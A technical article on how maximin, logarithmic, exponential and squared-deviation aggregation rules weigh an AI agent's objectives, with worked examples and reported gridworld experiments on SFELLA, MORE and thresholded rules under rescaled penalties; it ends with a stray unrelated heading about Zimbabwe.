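# When the worst-off objective decides: failures of maximin and concave aggregation at very large and very small deficits

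## How aggregation rules turn deficits into priorities

An artificial agent usually has several objectives. A household robot has to keep its battery charged, finish its chores and avoid hurting anyone, and many of its possible actions help with one of these and set back another. It needs an aggregation rule, a function that combines the levels of all the objectives into a single score for ranking its options. The simplest rule adds the levels up. Another family of rules gives most influence to whichever objective is furthest behind. Researchers have proposed such rules for AI agents that ought to be cautious, because an agent that follows them gains little by driving one objective up while another collapses. This family includes maximin and sums of logarithms, exponential penalties and squared errors. The weaknesses of these rules appear mostly when an objective is near the bottom or top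 of its scale.

Much of the thinking comes from physiology. An animal does not try to maximize its body temperature or its blood sugar. It holds each of them near a target, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formal model. They treat the animal's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable. Each variable has a set point, a target value from which both too little and too much count as bad. The distance from the current condition to the set points is the "drive":

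$$D=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ are constants that determine how the drive grows with the deviations (with $n=m=2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point). The reward from an event is how much it reduces the drive. With $n>m>1$, a fixed amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, restate the model and recommend it for robots that must look after several needs without an external reward signal. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes the usual engineering version, in which the agent learns to maximize a single reward that combines the deviations from all the set points.

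Suppose an agent has three objectives of this kind, energy, water and temperature, with current levels of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95 on a scale where 0 means depletion and 1 means the set point. The deficit of an objective is how far its level $x$ falls below the set point, $d=1-x$, so the three deficits are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.05. The agent has almost run out of energy, is somewhat thirsty and is very slightly cold. Every rule in the worst-first family gives energy the highest priority, but the rules differ in how far ahead of the others they place it and how much water or warmth the agent should give up for it.

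### Why designers reject a plain sum

This agent scores 1.6 under a plain sum. Suppose it can make one of two trips. A trip for food raises energy to 0.35 and leaves the rest unchanged, for a total of 1.9. A trip for water fills the tank to 1.0 but uses up the remaining energy, for a total of 1.95. The sum therefore ranks the trip for water higher, even though it leaves the agent with no energy. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) points out that a double helping of food does nothing for an animal that has had no water, nor does plenty of water help one that has not eaten.

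*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives a small numerical example. One policy gives two users utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. Maximizing the sum selects the first policy, with a total of 10 rather than 8, even though it leaves one user with nothing. The paper also describes a hypothetical logistics company that trains an agent to maximize completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but service to some locations gets worse because the agent concentrates on places that are easy to serve. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected locations, service to other locations gets worse.

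Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because a weighted sum has a fixed exchange rate between objectives. If energy counts three times as much as water, the agent gives up 0.01 of energy whenever it can get more than 0.03 of water in return, whether its energy level is 0.9 or 0.05. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) describes achievements on different objectives as interchangeable in a linear sum.

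Designers want an exchange rate that changes with the objectives' levels. Fan and colleagues formalize this with the Pigou-Dalton principle from the literature on fair division. Under this principle, a transfer from a better-off objective to a worse-off one should raise the score, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. In the example, shifting 0.1 from temperature to energy leaves the plain sum at 1.6 but raises the product of the three levels from 0.0285 to 0.0765.

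There are further reasons specific to AI safety. Pihlakas argues that an agent with an unbounded total to maximize will push whichever objective is most convenient to an extreme, whereas an agent whose objectives all have set points can reach a state where it has nothing left to do. The argument also applies to safety itself, since an agent without diminishing returns on a safety objective might use all its resources to check that it is safe. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, start from the case where each objective stands for a different human value and nobody can state a conversion rate between them. They argue that the conservative course is then to avoid very bad outcomes on any objective. They also invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If no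 single measure can dominate the score, each one should come under less pressure. They leave testing this to future work, so this part of the case is still only an argument and is much easier to dispute than the arithmetic against the plain sum.

### The rules

The most direct remedy is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst objective is highest. The score of an option is

$$S_{\min}=\min_i x_i$$

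The trip for food scores 0.35 and the trip for water scores 0, so the agent goes for food. But maximin scores each option only by its minimum. If the agent can't change its energy, an option that raises water from 0.6 to 0.9 scores the same as one that lets water fall to 0.1.

Leximin fills this gap by breaking ties with the second-worst objective, then the third-worst, and so on. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, define it by sorting: arrange the levels of each option in ascending order, compare two options from the low end, and let the earliest difference decide. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, give an example with the options (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). Maximin rules out (8, 7, 1), whose minimum is 1, and cannot separate the other two, whose minimum is 2. Leximin picks (5, 2,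 4), because its second-smallest number is 4 and that of (2, 6, 3) is 3. A plain sum would have picked (8, 7, 1), with 16 against 11 and 11. (Smith and colleagues use the word "leximin" differently, for a rule that works through the objectives in an order that the designer lays down beforehand.)

Strict rules of this kind have practical drawbacks. Hartman and colleagues point out that, for indivisible goods and recipients with additive utilities, giving each item to whoever values it most maximizes the sum of utilities. Maximizing the minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Smith and colleagues object that a strict minimum could become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. A designer could soften it with a threshold, so that the agent brings every objective up to a required level before pursuing further gains. But the right threshold may be impossible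 to know in advance, and a priority that fades gradually may fit human values better than an absolute priority that ends at a threshold.

Soft maximin is their way out. It passes each objective through a concave transform, a function under which each further unit of gain adds less, and then sums the results. The worst objective gets most of the weight but not all of it. Three transforms recur in this literature:

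$$S_{\log}=\sum_i \ln x_i \qquad S_{\exp}=-\sum_i e^{-c\,x_i} \qquad S_{\mathrm{sq}}=-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i^*-x_i)^2$$

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the levels, so the logarithmic rule ranks options exactly as their product does. Economists know the product, or its $n$-th root, the geometric mean, as Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues place it within a family of power means:

$$W_p=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

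The power mean is the ordinary average at $p=1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. For the agent with levels of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95, it is 0.53 at $p=1$, 0.31 at the geometric mean, 0.13 at $p=-1$ and 0.05 in the limit. Changing an objective's unit, such as measuring water in millilitres instead of litres, does not change how the geometric mean ranks options, because it multiplies the product for every option by the same factor. The minimum and the squared deviation depend on how the designer scales each objective, so the example puts all three objectives on a common scale.

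Al-Husaini and Rolf use the exponential rule with $c=1$ as a soft version of the minimum. Since $x=1-d$, the term $e^{-cx}$ equals $e^{-c}\,e^{cd}$, and the constant factor $e^{-c}$ affects no ranking. The rule is therefore equivalent to a penalty of $\exp(cd)$ on each deficit. The constant $c$ sets how soft the rule is. Abernethy and colleagues prove that as $c$ grows without limit, the option with the smallest exponential sum approaches the leximin choice. The proof requires the set of options to be "stable", which means roughly that tiny errors in the step-by-step computation of leximin cannot lead to a result far from the right one. Of their three example vectors, the exponential rule still prefers (8, 7, 1) at $c=0.4$, as the plain sum does, but prefers (5, 2, 4) at $c=0.5$.

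An exponential rule over many objectives, however, only guarantees that the two smallest components come within roughly $(\log n)/c$ of their leximin values. All the others can remain far below theirs even when $c$ is very large.

Engineers often take the logarithm of the exponential sum, which brings the score back to the original units. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, uses this form to merge several constraints into one smooth function:

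$$\operatorname{softmin}_\kappa=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

The result never exceeds the true minimum and never falls more than $(\ln N)/\kappa$ below it. For the three levels in the example, $\kappa=5$ gives 0.036 where the true minimum is 0.05, and $\kappa=20$ gives 0.05 to within a millionth. A larger $\kappa$ improves accuracy but makes transitions sharper. When two objectives have nearly equal levels, a slight change in either moves most of the weight from one to the other.

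Pihlakas suggests squared deviation, with a weight $w_i$ for the importance of each objective. This resembles fitting a regression line, except that the errors run over objectives instead of data points. As written, it is the only one of the three transforms that penalizes exceeding the set point, since the logarithm and the exponential both give higher scores for further increases. Smith and colleagues propose a function that also squares its measures of safety and other soft constraints. Such a measure can be the negated absolute deviation from a set point, $-|d|$, so that a miss in either direction lowers the score. Another of their functions uses $\ln(x+1)$ for gains and a negative exponential for losses, so gains keep adding to the score without an upper limit.

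### Marginal weights in the three-variable example

The marginal weight of an objective is the rate at which the aggregate score rises as that objective improves. This is the slope of the transform at the current level, which is $1/x$ for the logarithm, $2(1-x)$ for squared deviation with equal weights, and $c\,e^{cd}$ for the exponential penalty. Under the minimum, the lowest objective has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0.

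| Rule | Energy (at 0.05) | Water (at 0.6) | Temperature (at 0.95) | Energy's share of all weight | Loss of water that cancels a gain of 0.01 in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.01 |
| Squared deviation | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 68% | 0.023 |
| Logarithm | 20 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 88% | 0.10 |
| Exponential penalty, exp(5*d*) | 578 | 36.9 | 6.4 | 93% | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.55 |

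Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying a whole rule by ten doesn't change any ranking. The last column expresses those ratios as the amount of one objective the agent would give up for a gain in another. Under the logarithm, a rise in energy from 0.05 to 0.06 exactly offsets a fall in water from 0.6 to 0.5, since the product of the two stays at 0.03. Under the minimum, the agent would let water drop almost to 0.05 for the same gain in energy.

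The logarithm and squared deviation both give energy 19 times the weight of temperature, but they agree only because 0.05 and 0.95 add up to 1. They differ on water. Squared deviation gives water eight times the weight of temperature, because the weight is proportional to the deficit. The logarithm gives it only 1.6 times the weight, because the logarithm is steep only near zero and so treats an objective at 0.6 as nearly satisfied.

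With the exponential penalty, the constant $c$ determines how much more weight a larger deficit gets. The ratio between two weights is $e^{c}$ raised to the difference between their deficits. Energy and water differ by 0.55, so energy has 1.7 times the weight of water at $c=1$, 15.6 times at $c=5$, 245 times at $c=10$, and about 60,000 times at $c=20$. Energy has 2.5 times the weight of temperature at $c=1$, 90 times at $c=5$, and about 8,100 times at $c=10$. Depending on $c$, the same formula can behave almost like a plain sum or almost like maximin, and nothing about food or water determines which value a designer should choose. A designer who switches from fractions to percentages and leaves $c$ at 5 also multiplies the effective constant by a hundred. Al-Husaini and Rolf use this sensitivity on purpose. They give an objective priority by subtracting a constant from its value inside the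 exponential, and subtracting 5 multiplies its weight by 148.

In all these sums, an objective's weight depends only on its own level. In Keramati and Gutkin's drive, it also depends on the levels of the other objectives, because the root covers the whole sum. With $n=m=2$, the weight of water in the example is 0.39, but it would be 0.99 if the agent's energy were at its set point. Great hunger therefore more than halves the reward for a drink. Yoshida and colleagues count this suppression in the model's favour, since experimenters have observed it in animals. The root changes the size of the rewards from which the agent learns, but not which final state the agent ranks highest.

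Marginal weights shift as soon as the agent acts. If effort helped all three objectives equally, an agent under any of the concave rules would raise energy to 0.6 before working on water, and then alternate between the two. Pihlakas warns against following the weights too literally at that stage, because an agent that rebalances at every moment runs back and forth between food and water and collects too little of both. The designer therefore also has to decide how long the agent may leave one objective unattended while it works on another.

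### Slopes at depletion and at the set point

The largest differences between the rules appear at the two ends of the scale, which none of the three variables has quite reached.

| Rule | Slope at depletion (*x* = 0) | Slope at the set point (*x* = 1, from below) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | infinite | 1 |
| Exponential penalty, exp(5*d*) | 742 | 5 |
| Squared deviation | 2 | 0 |
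| Minimum | 1 for the lowest objective, 0 for the others | 1 for the lowest objective, 0 for the others |

The logarithm's slope grows without limit as an objective nears depletion, and is still 1 at the set point. When all the objectives are close to their set points, their weights are all close to 1, and the logarithm behaves much like the plain sum that designers adopted it to avoid. The slope of squared deviation never exceeds 2, however large the deficit, and falls to zero at the set point. The exponential penalty's slope is finite at depletion and positive at the set point, and the two values differ by a factor of $e^c$. Under the minimum, only rank matters, so an objective at 0.98 has all the weight if the others are at 0.99.

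Four failures follow, and no rule is equally prone to all of them. When an objective is nearly depleted, its penalty can grow so large that no gain elsewhere outweighs even a slight risk to it. The logarithm and the steeper exponentials are the most prone to this, and squared deviation is the least. An agent can also work indefinitely on an objective that no available effort can restore to its set point, while neglecting objectives it could still help. Pihlakas calls such an objective a "negative utility monster". When all objectives are close to their set points, the agent can become nearly indifferent between its options, especially under squared deviation, where an objective at 0.99 has a weight of only 0.02 and almost any drawback of acting outweighs the benefit. Finally, measurement noise can make an objective look worse than it is and lead the agent to sacrifice real gains elsewhere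 for a shortfall that does not exist. With a sensor error of up to 0.02 either way on an energy level of 0.05, the logarithmic weight can fall anywhere between 14 and 33, but the weight under squared deviation stays between 1.86 and 1.94.

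## Gridworld agents when the safety penalty is multiplied by a hundred

A researcher can easily create a very large penalty by changing the unit of one objective in an agent that already balances two. Smith and colleagues did this with small simulated agents that carry bottles. They multiplied the penalty for dropping a bottle by ten and by a hundred, and compared soft maximin with a threshold rule and a plain sum. They expected soft maximin to handle such changes well, and in several settings it did, but at a factor of a hundred it lost far more than the plain sum.

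### The bottle task

The agent moves along a strip of five tiles. Bottles come from a source at one end, and the agent has to deliver two of them to the other end. It can move left, move right or pick up a bottle, and it can hold two at once. When it holds two, there is a 10% chance on each of the three middle tiles that one falls. In one version of the task the agent can pick up the fallen bottle, and in the other the bottle breaks.

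The agent learns from two rewards. The delivery objective gives a reward of 25 for each bottle delivered and subtracts 1 per time step. The impact objective subtracts 1 when a bottle lands on the ground. A separate performance measure, which the agent does not receive, equals the delivery total minus 50 for every bottle still on the ground at the end.

The design comes from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Vamplew, Foale and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can finish its job with few side effects when its reward function leaves out part of what the designer cares about. In the bottle task, the agent receives a penalty of 1 where the penalty in the hidden measure is 50.

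Two trips with one bottle each take fourteen steps and score 36, without any risk. Carrying both at once takes six steps and scores 44 if nothing falls, but something falls 27% of the time. With breakable bottles, this lowers the average to about 28, so two trips are better. Carrying both is better when the bottles are unbreakable, because the agent loses only a step or so picking up a dropped bottle and the average stays near 43.7. The published scores after training are so close to these values that you can usually tell from them which habit an agent has learned.

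### Rules for weighing a dropped bottle

For each action, the agent keeps a separate estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward for each objective. The rules differ in how they combine an action's two Q-values when the agent chooses what to do.

Smith and colleagues' main proposal is SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It is their transform with a logarithm for gains and a negative exponential for losses:

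$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

The two halves meet at zero, where both have a slope of 1. Above zero the slope is $1/(x+1)$, which falls slowly as $x$ increases, and below zero it is $e^{-x}$, which grows exponentially as $x$ decreases.

Rolf, who also co-wrote *Getting Priorities Right*, had earlier proposed MORE ("multi-objective reward exponential"), which uses $-e^{-x}$ for both gains and losses. MORE and SFELLA have the same slope for every loss, but they differ on gains because MORE's score can never rise above zero, however much the agent collects. Smith and colleagues also ran a version of MORE they call ELA, which adds 1 to each transformed value. The constant doesn't change any ranking, and the two behaved identically in a supplementary test.

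The thresholded lexicographic rule of Vamplew and colleagues has no smooth curve. The designer sets an acceptable level $T$ for the impact objective. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\min(Q_{\text{impact}},\,T)$$

and uses the delivery Q-value only to break ties. Every action that meets the threshold ties with every other such action, so a safe enough agent is free to pursue deliveries. An agent that cannot reach the threshold ignores deliveries altogether.

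Smith and colleagues compared these rules with a plain sum and with a rule that squares the impact objective and leaves the delivery objective linear. The squared rule assumes the impact objective never goes above zero. The environments broke this assumption because their impact objective measures changes in impact, so an agent regains the lost point when it picks a bottle back up. The squared rule's results are therefore a poor test of squared penalties in general.

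### Scores during and after learning

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, choosing actions almost at random at first and later almost always taking the one it rated best. It then ran another 100 episodes with learning switched off. Smith and colleagues repeated every condition 100 times. The table shows the average hidden performance with the original impact penalty and with the penalty multiplied by 100.

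| Task and rule | During learning, ×1 | During learning, ×100 | After learning, ×1 | After learning, ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable, SFELLA | 27.99 | 18.67 | 43.64 | 39.37 |
| Unbreakable, thresholded | 27.09 | 14.60 | 43.63 | 37.80 |
| Unbreakable, squared | 28.71 | 25.66 | 43.70 | 43.55 |
| Unbreakable, plain sum | 28.76 | 27.42 | 43.70 | 43.62 |
| Breakable, SFELLA | 6.54 | −3.49 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
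| Breakable, thresholded | 1.81 | −0.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Breakable, squared | 1.43 | 2.22 | 25.90 | 36.00 |
| Breakable, plain sum | 1.48 | 6.05 | 27.42 | 36.00 |

With unbreakable bottles, SFELLA loses a third of its score during learning, the thresholded rule loses almost half, and the plain sum loses about 5%. With breakable bottles, SFELLA goes from the best score of the four to the worst, while the plain sum gains more than four points.

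The plain sum gains from the larger penalty because the original one was too small for it. At ×1 it learns to carry both bottles, since saving eight steps outweighs a 27% chance of losing about a point. Its final score of 27.42 is roughly what carrying both should earn. The larger penalty makes it switch to single trips. SFELLA had already learned single trips at the original scale, so it does not benefit from the increase.

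With breakable bottles, the gap disappears after learning, and all four rules score 36.00 at ×100. With unbreakable bottles, SFELLA still trails the plain sum by 4.25 points after learning, down from 8.75 during it. Its final score of 39.37 lies between the 36 of an agent that makes single trips and the 43.7 of one that carries both bottles. Some trained agents were probably still making single trips to avoid accidents they could have fixed in one step.

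How much this matters depends on where the agent learns. A developer who trains the agent in a simulator and deploys it only when training is finished can mostly ignore the middle columns of the breakable task. If the agent learns after deployment, every episode counts. SFELLA's drop of ten points per episode adds up to about 50,000 points over 5,000 episodes, equal to the penalty for a thousand broken bottles. Smith and colleagues stress scores during learning because an agent that makes fewer mistakes while it learns does less damage in the world, and by the same argument the result at ×100 counts against their function.

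The drop is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of runs. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported much the same pattern. SFELLA fell from 5.57 to −4.33 with breakable bottles and from 27.44 to 16.39 with unbreakable ones, slightly below the thresholded rule's 17.02.

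### Where SFELLA did better

At the original scale, SFELLA learns the breakable task much faster than its rivals. It scores 6.54, compared with 1.81 for the thresholded rule, although both eventually learn to carry one bottle at a time, which is safe. Thresholded agents learn more slowly because they can get stuck after picking up two bottles. They cannot put one down, and every step towards the goal carries a risk that exceeds the threshold. In some runs, the thresholded agent's delivery score stalled around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. SFELLA always gives deliveries some weight, so it still has an incentive to move.

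To check that smoothness was the cause, Smith and colleagues rounded SFELLA's inputs to increasingly coarse steps. With the impact objective rounded to the nearest 0.01, SFELLA scored 6.61 on breakable bottles. Its score fell to 4.08 when they rounded to the nearest 1, and to 1.39, below the thresholded rule's score, when they rounded to the nearest 100. The agent seems to learn faster because it can respond to small differences in impact that a threshold would remove.

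SFELLA also copes well when the delivery objective changes scale. Smith and colleagues multiplied that objective by factors from 0.01 to 100, and SFELLA's score on breakable bottles during learning stayed between 5.51 and 6.54. After learning, it made the safe single trips at every scale. The plain sum did so only when deliveries had little weight, and at ×100 its final score was 16.25. SFELLA did badly once in this series, with unbreakable bottles and deliveries multiplied by 100, when its score after learning was 33.23, about ten points below every other rule. The logarithm is nearly flat at such large values, so the agent may have been unable to tell a good route from a mediocre one.

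The experiments included two further tasks. In the first, an agent walks to a goal through doors that it should close behind it. SFELLA learned to close them at every scale of the delivery objective, and it was the only rule to do so when the impact penalty was a tenth of its original size. In the second, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can take a short route that permanently jams the box in a corner, or a longer one that it can undo. The short route scores −4 and the long one 40. After learning at the original scale, the thresholded rule scored 40.00 and SFELLA 4.36, which is the average if 19 runs out of 100 found the long route and 81 jammed the box. In the workshop version, SFELLA had narrowly beaten the thresholded rule on this task during learning, by 11.06 to 10.91. In the journal version, SFELLA scored −10.29 and the thresholded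 rule 10.76. A change that large suggests that some detail of the implementation mattered a good deal.

Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA's advantage over the thresholded rule would be greatest when the impact penalty changed scale, and they call the support for this mixed. In their table, SFELLA is significantly better in six of the sixteen rescaled conditions (they report five in the text) and significantly worse in two, both at ×100. They also write that with breakable bottles SFELLA "never performed worse" than the thresholded rule, but in their table it scores −3.49 against the thresholded rule's −0.48. They do mention the poor result at high penalties later in the paper.

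### Why a factor of a hundred does so much

SFELLA tolerates a hundredfold change in gains but breaks down under a hundredfold change in losses because it transforms gains with a logarithm and losses with an exponential. Multiplying a large gain by 100 adds about 4.6 to its transformed value, whether the gain was 20 or 2,000, whereas multiplying a loss by 100 raises $e^{-x}$ to its hundredth power.

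SFELLA's slope is about 20 at −3 and about $10^{13}$ at −30. Smith and colleagues designed it for standardized inputs that mostly lie between −3 and 3, and they acknowledge that the values in these environments range much more widely. The squared rule's slope only rises from 6 to 60 over the same range, which may be why it lost so much less with unbreakable bottles.

In the bottle task, suppose an agent estimates the impact penalty for carrying two breakable bottles at 0.27, which is one point times a 27% chance of a fall. The slope there is 1.3, and the agent can sensibly compare the risk with the time it would save. At ×100 the same estimate is −27, where the slope is about $5\times10^{11}$. The full reward for two deliveries, 50 points, is only $\ln 51\approx3.9$ after the transform, so an error of $10^{-11}$ in the impact estimate is enough to outweigh both deliveries.

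Early in training the estimates are wrong by far more than that, so the agent chooses whichever action has the better impact estimate, almost regardless of deliveries. Vamplew and colleagues had already reported that noisy Q-values cause trouble for agents with non-linear rules for choosing actions. The trouble should fade as the estimates settle, and the scores after learning are consistent with that. At still larger penalties the arithmetic also fails. A standard 64-bit floating-point number cannot hold $e^{-x}$ once $x$ falls below about −709, so two losses of very different size both come out as infinite and the agent can't rank them.

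The plain sum has none of these problems. Its exchange rate rises from one point of delivery per point of impact to a hundred, and stays constant. It also has an advantage with unbreakable bottles, because the 100 points the agent loses when a bottle falls are cancelled by the 100 it gets back when it picks the bottle up.

The thresholded rule contains no exponential, but with unbreakable bottles its performance fell even further than SFELLA's. Its threshold $T$ is a fixed number that earlier work had tuned to the original penalty. When the penalty grows, a small risk that used to pass counts as a violation, and the agent stops pursuing deliveries. A designer who changes the penalty's units therefore has to rescale $T$ as well.

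The steep slope probably doesn't fully explain SFELLA's collapse on breakable bottles. In the workshop version, the purely exponential rule, ELA, treated losses exactly as SFELLA did, yet its score on breakable bottles fell only from 4.61 to 4.00 when the penalty rose a hundredfold. Something in the way SFELLA treats gains must also have contributed, but none of the experiments identifies what.

The results also depend on when the designer applies the exponential. In the experiments above, it acts on the estimated total of future reward. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022), a preprint of the journal article, includes an experiment missing from the article that applies the transform to each reward as it arrives. In that experiment, SFELLA lost its lead on breakable bottles and did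 much worse than the thresholded rule in the door task.

The two methods can value the same harm very differently. Ten separate losses of 1 come to about −17 if the agent transforms each loss before adding them, and to about −22,000 if it adds them before transforming the total. A single loss of 10 comes to about −22,000 either way. An agent that transforms each reward therefore penalizes one large accident over a thousand times more than ten small ones with the same total. The principle of putting the worst-off objective first doesn't determine which method is right.

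### Rescaling the inputs

Smith and colleagues propose to fix the scale before applying the transform. Each objective gets its own factor $c_i$, and the score becomes

$$\sum_i f(c_i x_i)$$

They suggest choosing $c_i$ so that the average absolute value of the objective is 1. Unlike ordinary standardization, this keeps zero fixed, so gains stay positive and losses stay negative. A more ambitious version would learn the factors and readjust them as the agent gathers experience. They left every $c_i$ at 1 in their experiments, so the proposal is untested.

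Calibrating the inputs would solve the problem as posed. If someone multiplies the whole impact objective by 100, its average absolute value also rises by a factor of 100 and the scaling factor $c_i$ falls to a hundredth of its previous value, so the product of $c_i$ and the objective doesn't change. An agent with correctly calibrated inputs would therefore behave identically at every scale in the table.

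Full calibration would discard information, though. Sometimes a penalty is a hundred times larger because the harm is a hundred times worse, and a calibrated agent would treat that harm the same as the smaller one. Smith and colleagues suggest that SFELLA may be most useful where an agent should behave differently when rewards or penalties are extremely large, and full calibration would remove that benefit. A designer has to decide which changes in scale are meaningful and which are accidents of measurement, because the formula cannot distinguish them.

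Rare harms are a more serious problem. Suppose the average covers the agent's experience, and a particular accident always has the same size. If it happens in one episode out of three, calibration sets its value to −3, at the edge of the range SFELLA was designed for. If it happens in one out of thirty, its value becomes −30, and the slope is back at $10^{13}$. Calibration therefore works worst for safety penalties, which are usually zero in most episodes.

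Readjusting the factors during training would add to the problem. As the agent learns to avoid accidents, they become rarer and the factor grows, so the next accident counts for more than the last, and the agent would become more cautious as it became safer. A designer could calibrate the factors once and then freeze them, but the agent would then be exposed to any later change in scale.

Smith and colleagues mention another way to set the scale, used in earlier research on side effects, in which the designer picks a mild action and makes its penalty the unit. This avoids the problem with rare events because the unit no longer depends on how often anything happens. But an accident thirty times as bad as the mild action still scores −30. If losses are passed through an exponential, the designer needs to either know the worst plausible loss in advance or cap the slope beyond some point and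 accept that the agent will not become more cautious past it.

They also suggest a safeguard that does not change the formula. The agent should ask a person when the non-linear rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other workable plan. The stuck bottle-carrying agent would then ask for help. If the penalty is badly scaled, however, such vetoes would be common, and the supervisor would spend much of the day answering questions.

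In the later paper *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) return to rules that rank objectives in a strict order. They point out that earlier methods of this kind lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes for several of these failures and a new method that optimizes the agent's policy directly. Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles* documents that the bottle tasks are now in a public benchmark library, with a three-part reward instead of the two-part reward Smith and colleagues used. A replication would therefore take little work, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published one for the rescaling experiments, or a test of the calibration proposal.

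### Gold that is worth more and attracts fewer visits

The remaining experiment concerns an objective that is doing well. Smith and colleagues used a task from Rolf in which an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with an empty tile in between. Standing on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Standing on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The empty tile removes 0.001 of each. They then added a gold tile, which removes 0.018 food and 0.09 drink per step. Gold never runs down once the agent has collected it.

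A later passage of the article gives different values, 0.10 for drink and 0.02 for food, but the reported results show that the first set is correct. In the task without gold, the MORE agent spent 56.3% of its time on the drink tile, 10.6% on the food tile and 33.1% in between. With the first set of values, this gives a net gain of 0.0014 drink per step, which matches the reported figure. The second set would give 0.046, about thirty times too much.

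Without gold, a plain sum settles on one resource and neglects the other, to save itself the walk. MORE and SFELLA both alternate, and they divide their time almost identically. The quantities in this task are fractions of a unit, well inside the range where the exponential is gentle, and neither agent shows anything like the collapse of the bottle carriers. (MORE crosses the empty tile slightly more often, since it tries harder to keep food and drink in balance at every moment.)

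The two rules diverge once gold becomes valuable. At a value of 0.1 per step on the gold tile, both agents practically ignored it and spent less than 0.1% of their time there. Smith and colleagues then doubled the value repeatedly, up to 1.6. SFELLA went to the gold tile more and more often, levelling off between 0.8 and 1.6. MORE's visits peaked when the gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined after that. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and MORE spent 40.0. That amounts to about 413 units of gold against 64. (The article gives 413.4 as the difference, but it is SFELLA's total.)

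A simplified calculation shows why a resource can attract fewer visits as it becomes more valuable. Let each visit bring $v$ gold, and let $k$ be the number of visits within the period that the agent takes into account. Each visit costs 0.018 food and 0.09 drink. Near zero both transforms have a slope of about 1, so the cost in score is roughly $C=0.108$. The agent keeps visiting until the next visit is worth no more than it costs. For MORE that happens when

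$$v\,e^{-kv}=C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\ln(v/C)}{v}$$

and for SFELLA when

$$\frac{v}{1+kv}=C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{1}{C}-\frac{1}{v}$$

| Gold per visit | MORE, visits per period | SFELLA, visits per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.6 |

The calculation leaves out walking time and treats the cost as constant, but it reproduces the main features of the experiment. Neither agent visits the gold at 0.1. MORE's visits peak at $v=eC$, about 0.29, which is inside the range where the simulated agents peaked. At 1.6, SFELLA makes about five times as many visits as MORE, compared with six and a half times in the simulation.

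Under MORE, a few visits to high-value gold bring the gold objective so close to its ceiling that another visit adds almost nothing, while each visit still reduces food and drink by the same amount. As the gold's value rises, the agent still ends up with more of it but spends less effort on getting it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the gold stands for. If it stands for an objective with a set point, the agent should stop once it has enough. But if it stands for something the designer wants to keep increasing, such as money earned or patients treated, an agent using MORE passes up large gains to avoid trivial losses.

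SFELLA's logarithm removes the ceiling. Smith and colleagues suspect that its visits might also start to fall at values above 1.6, but in the simplified model the visits never fall and only approach a limit of $1/C$, about nine per period.

At the highest gold value, SFELLA's food and drink balances were about −2 per thousand steps, so the agent used slightly more than it took in while collecting the extra gold. Smith and colleagues regard this as a small sacrifice for so much gold. That is true in their environment, because nothing happens to an agent that runs out of food. The agent's record of past intake also fades by 1% per step, so a steady loss of 0.002 per step never lowers it by more than 0.2. A real animal or a battery-powered robot with the same habits would eventually run out of energy.

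## Zimbabwe in the 2010 Human Development Index

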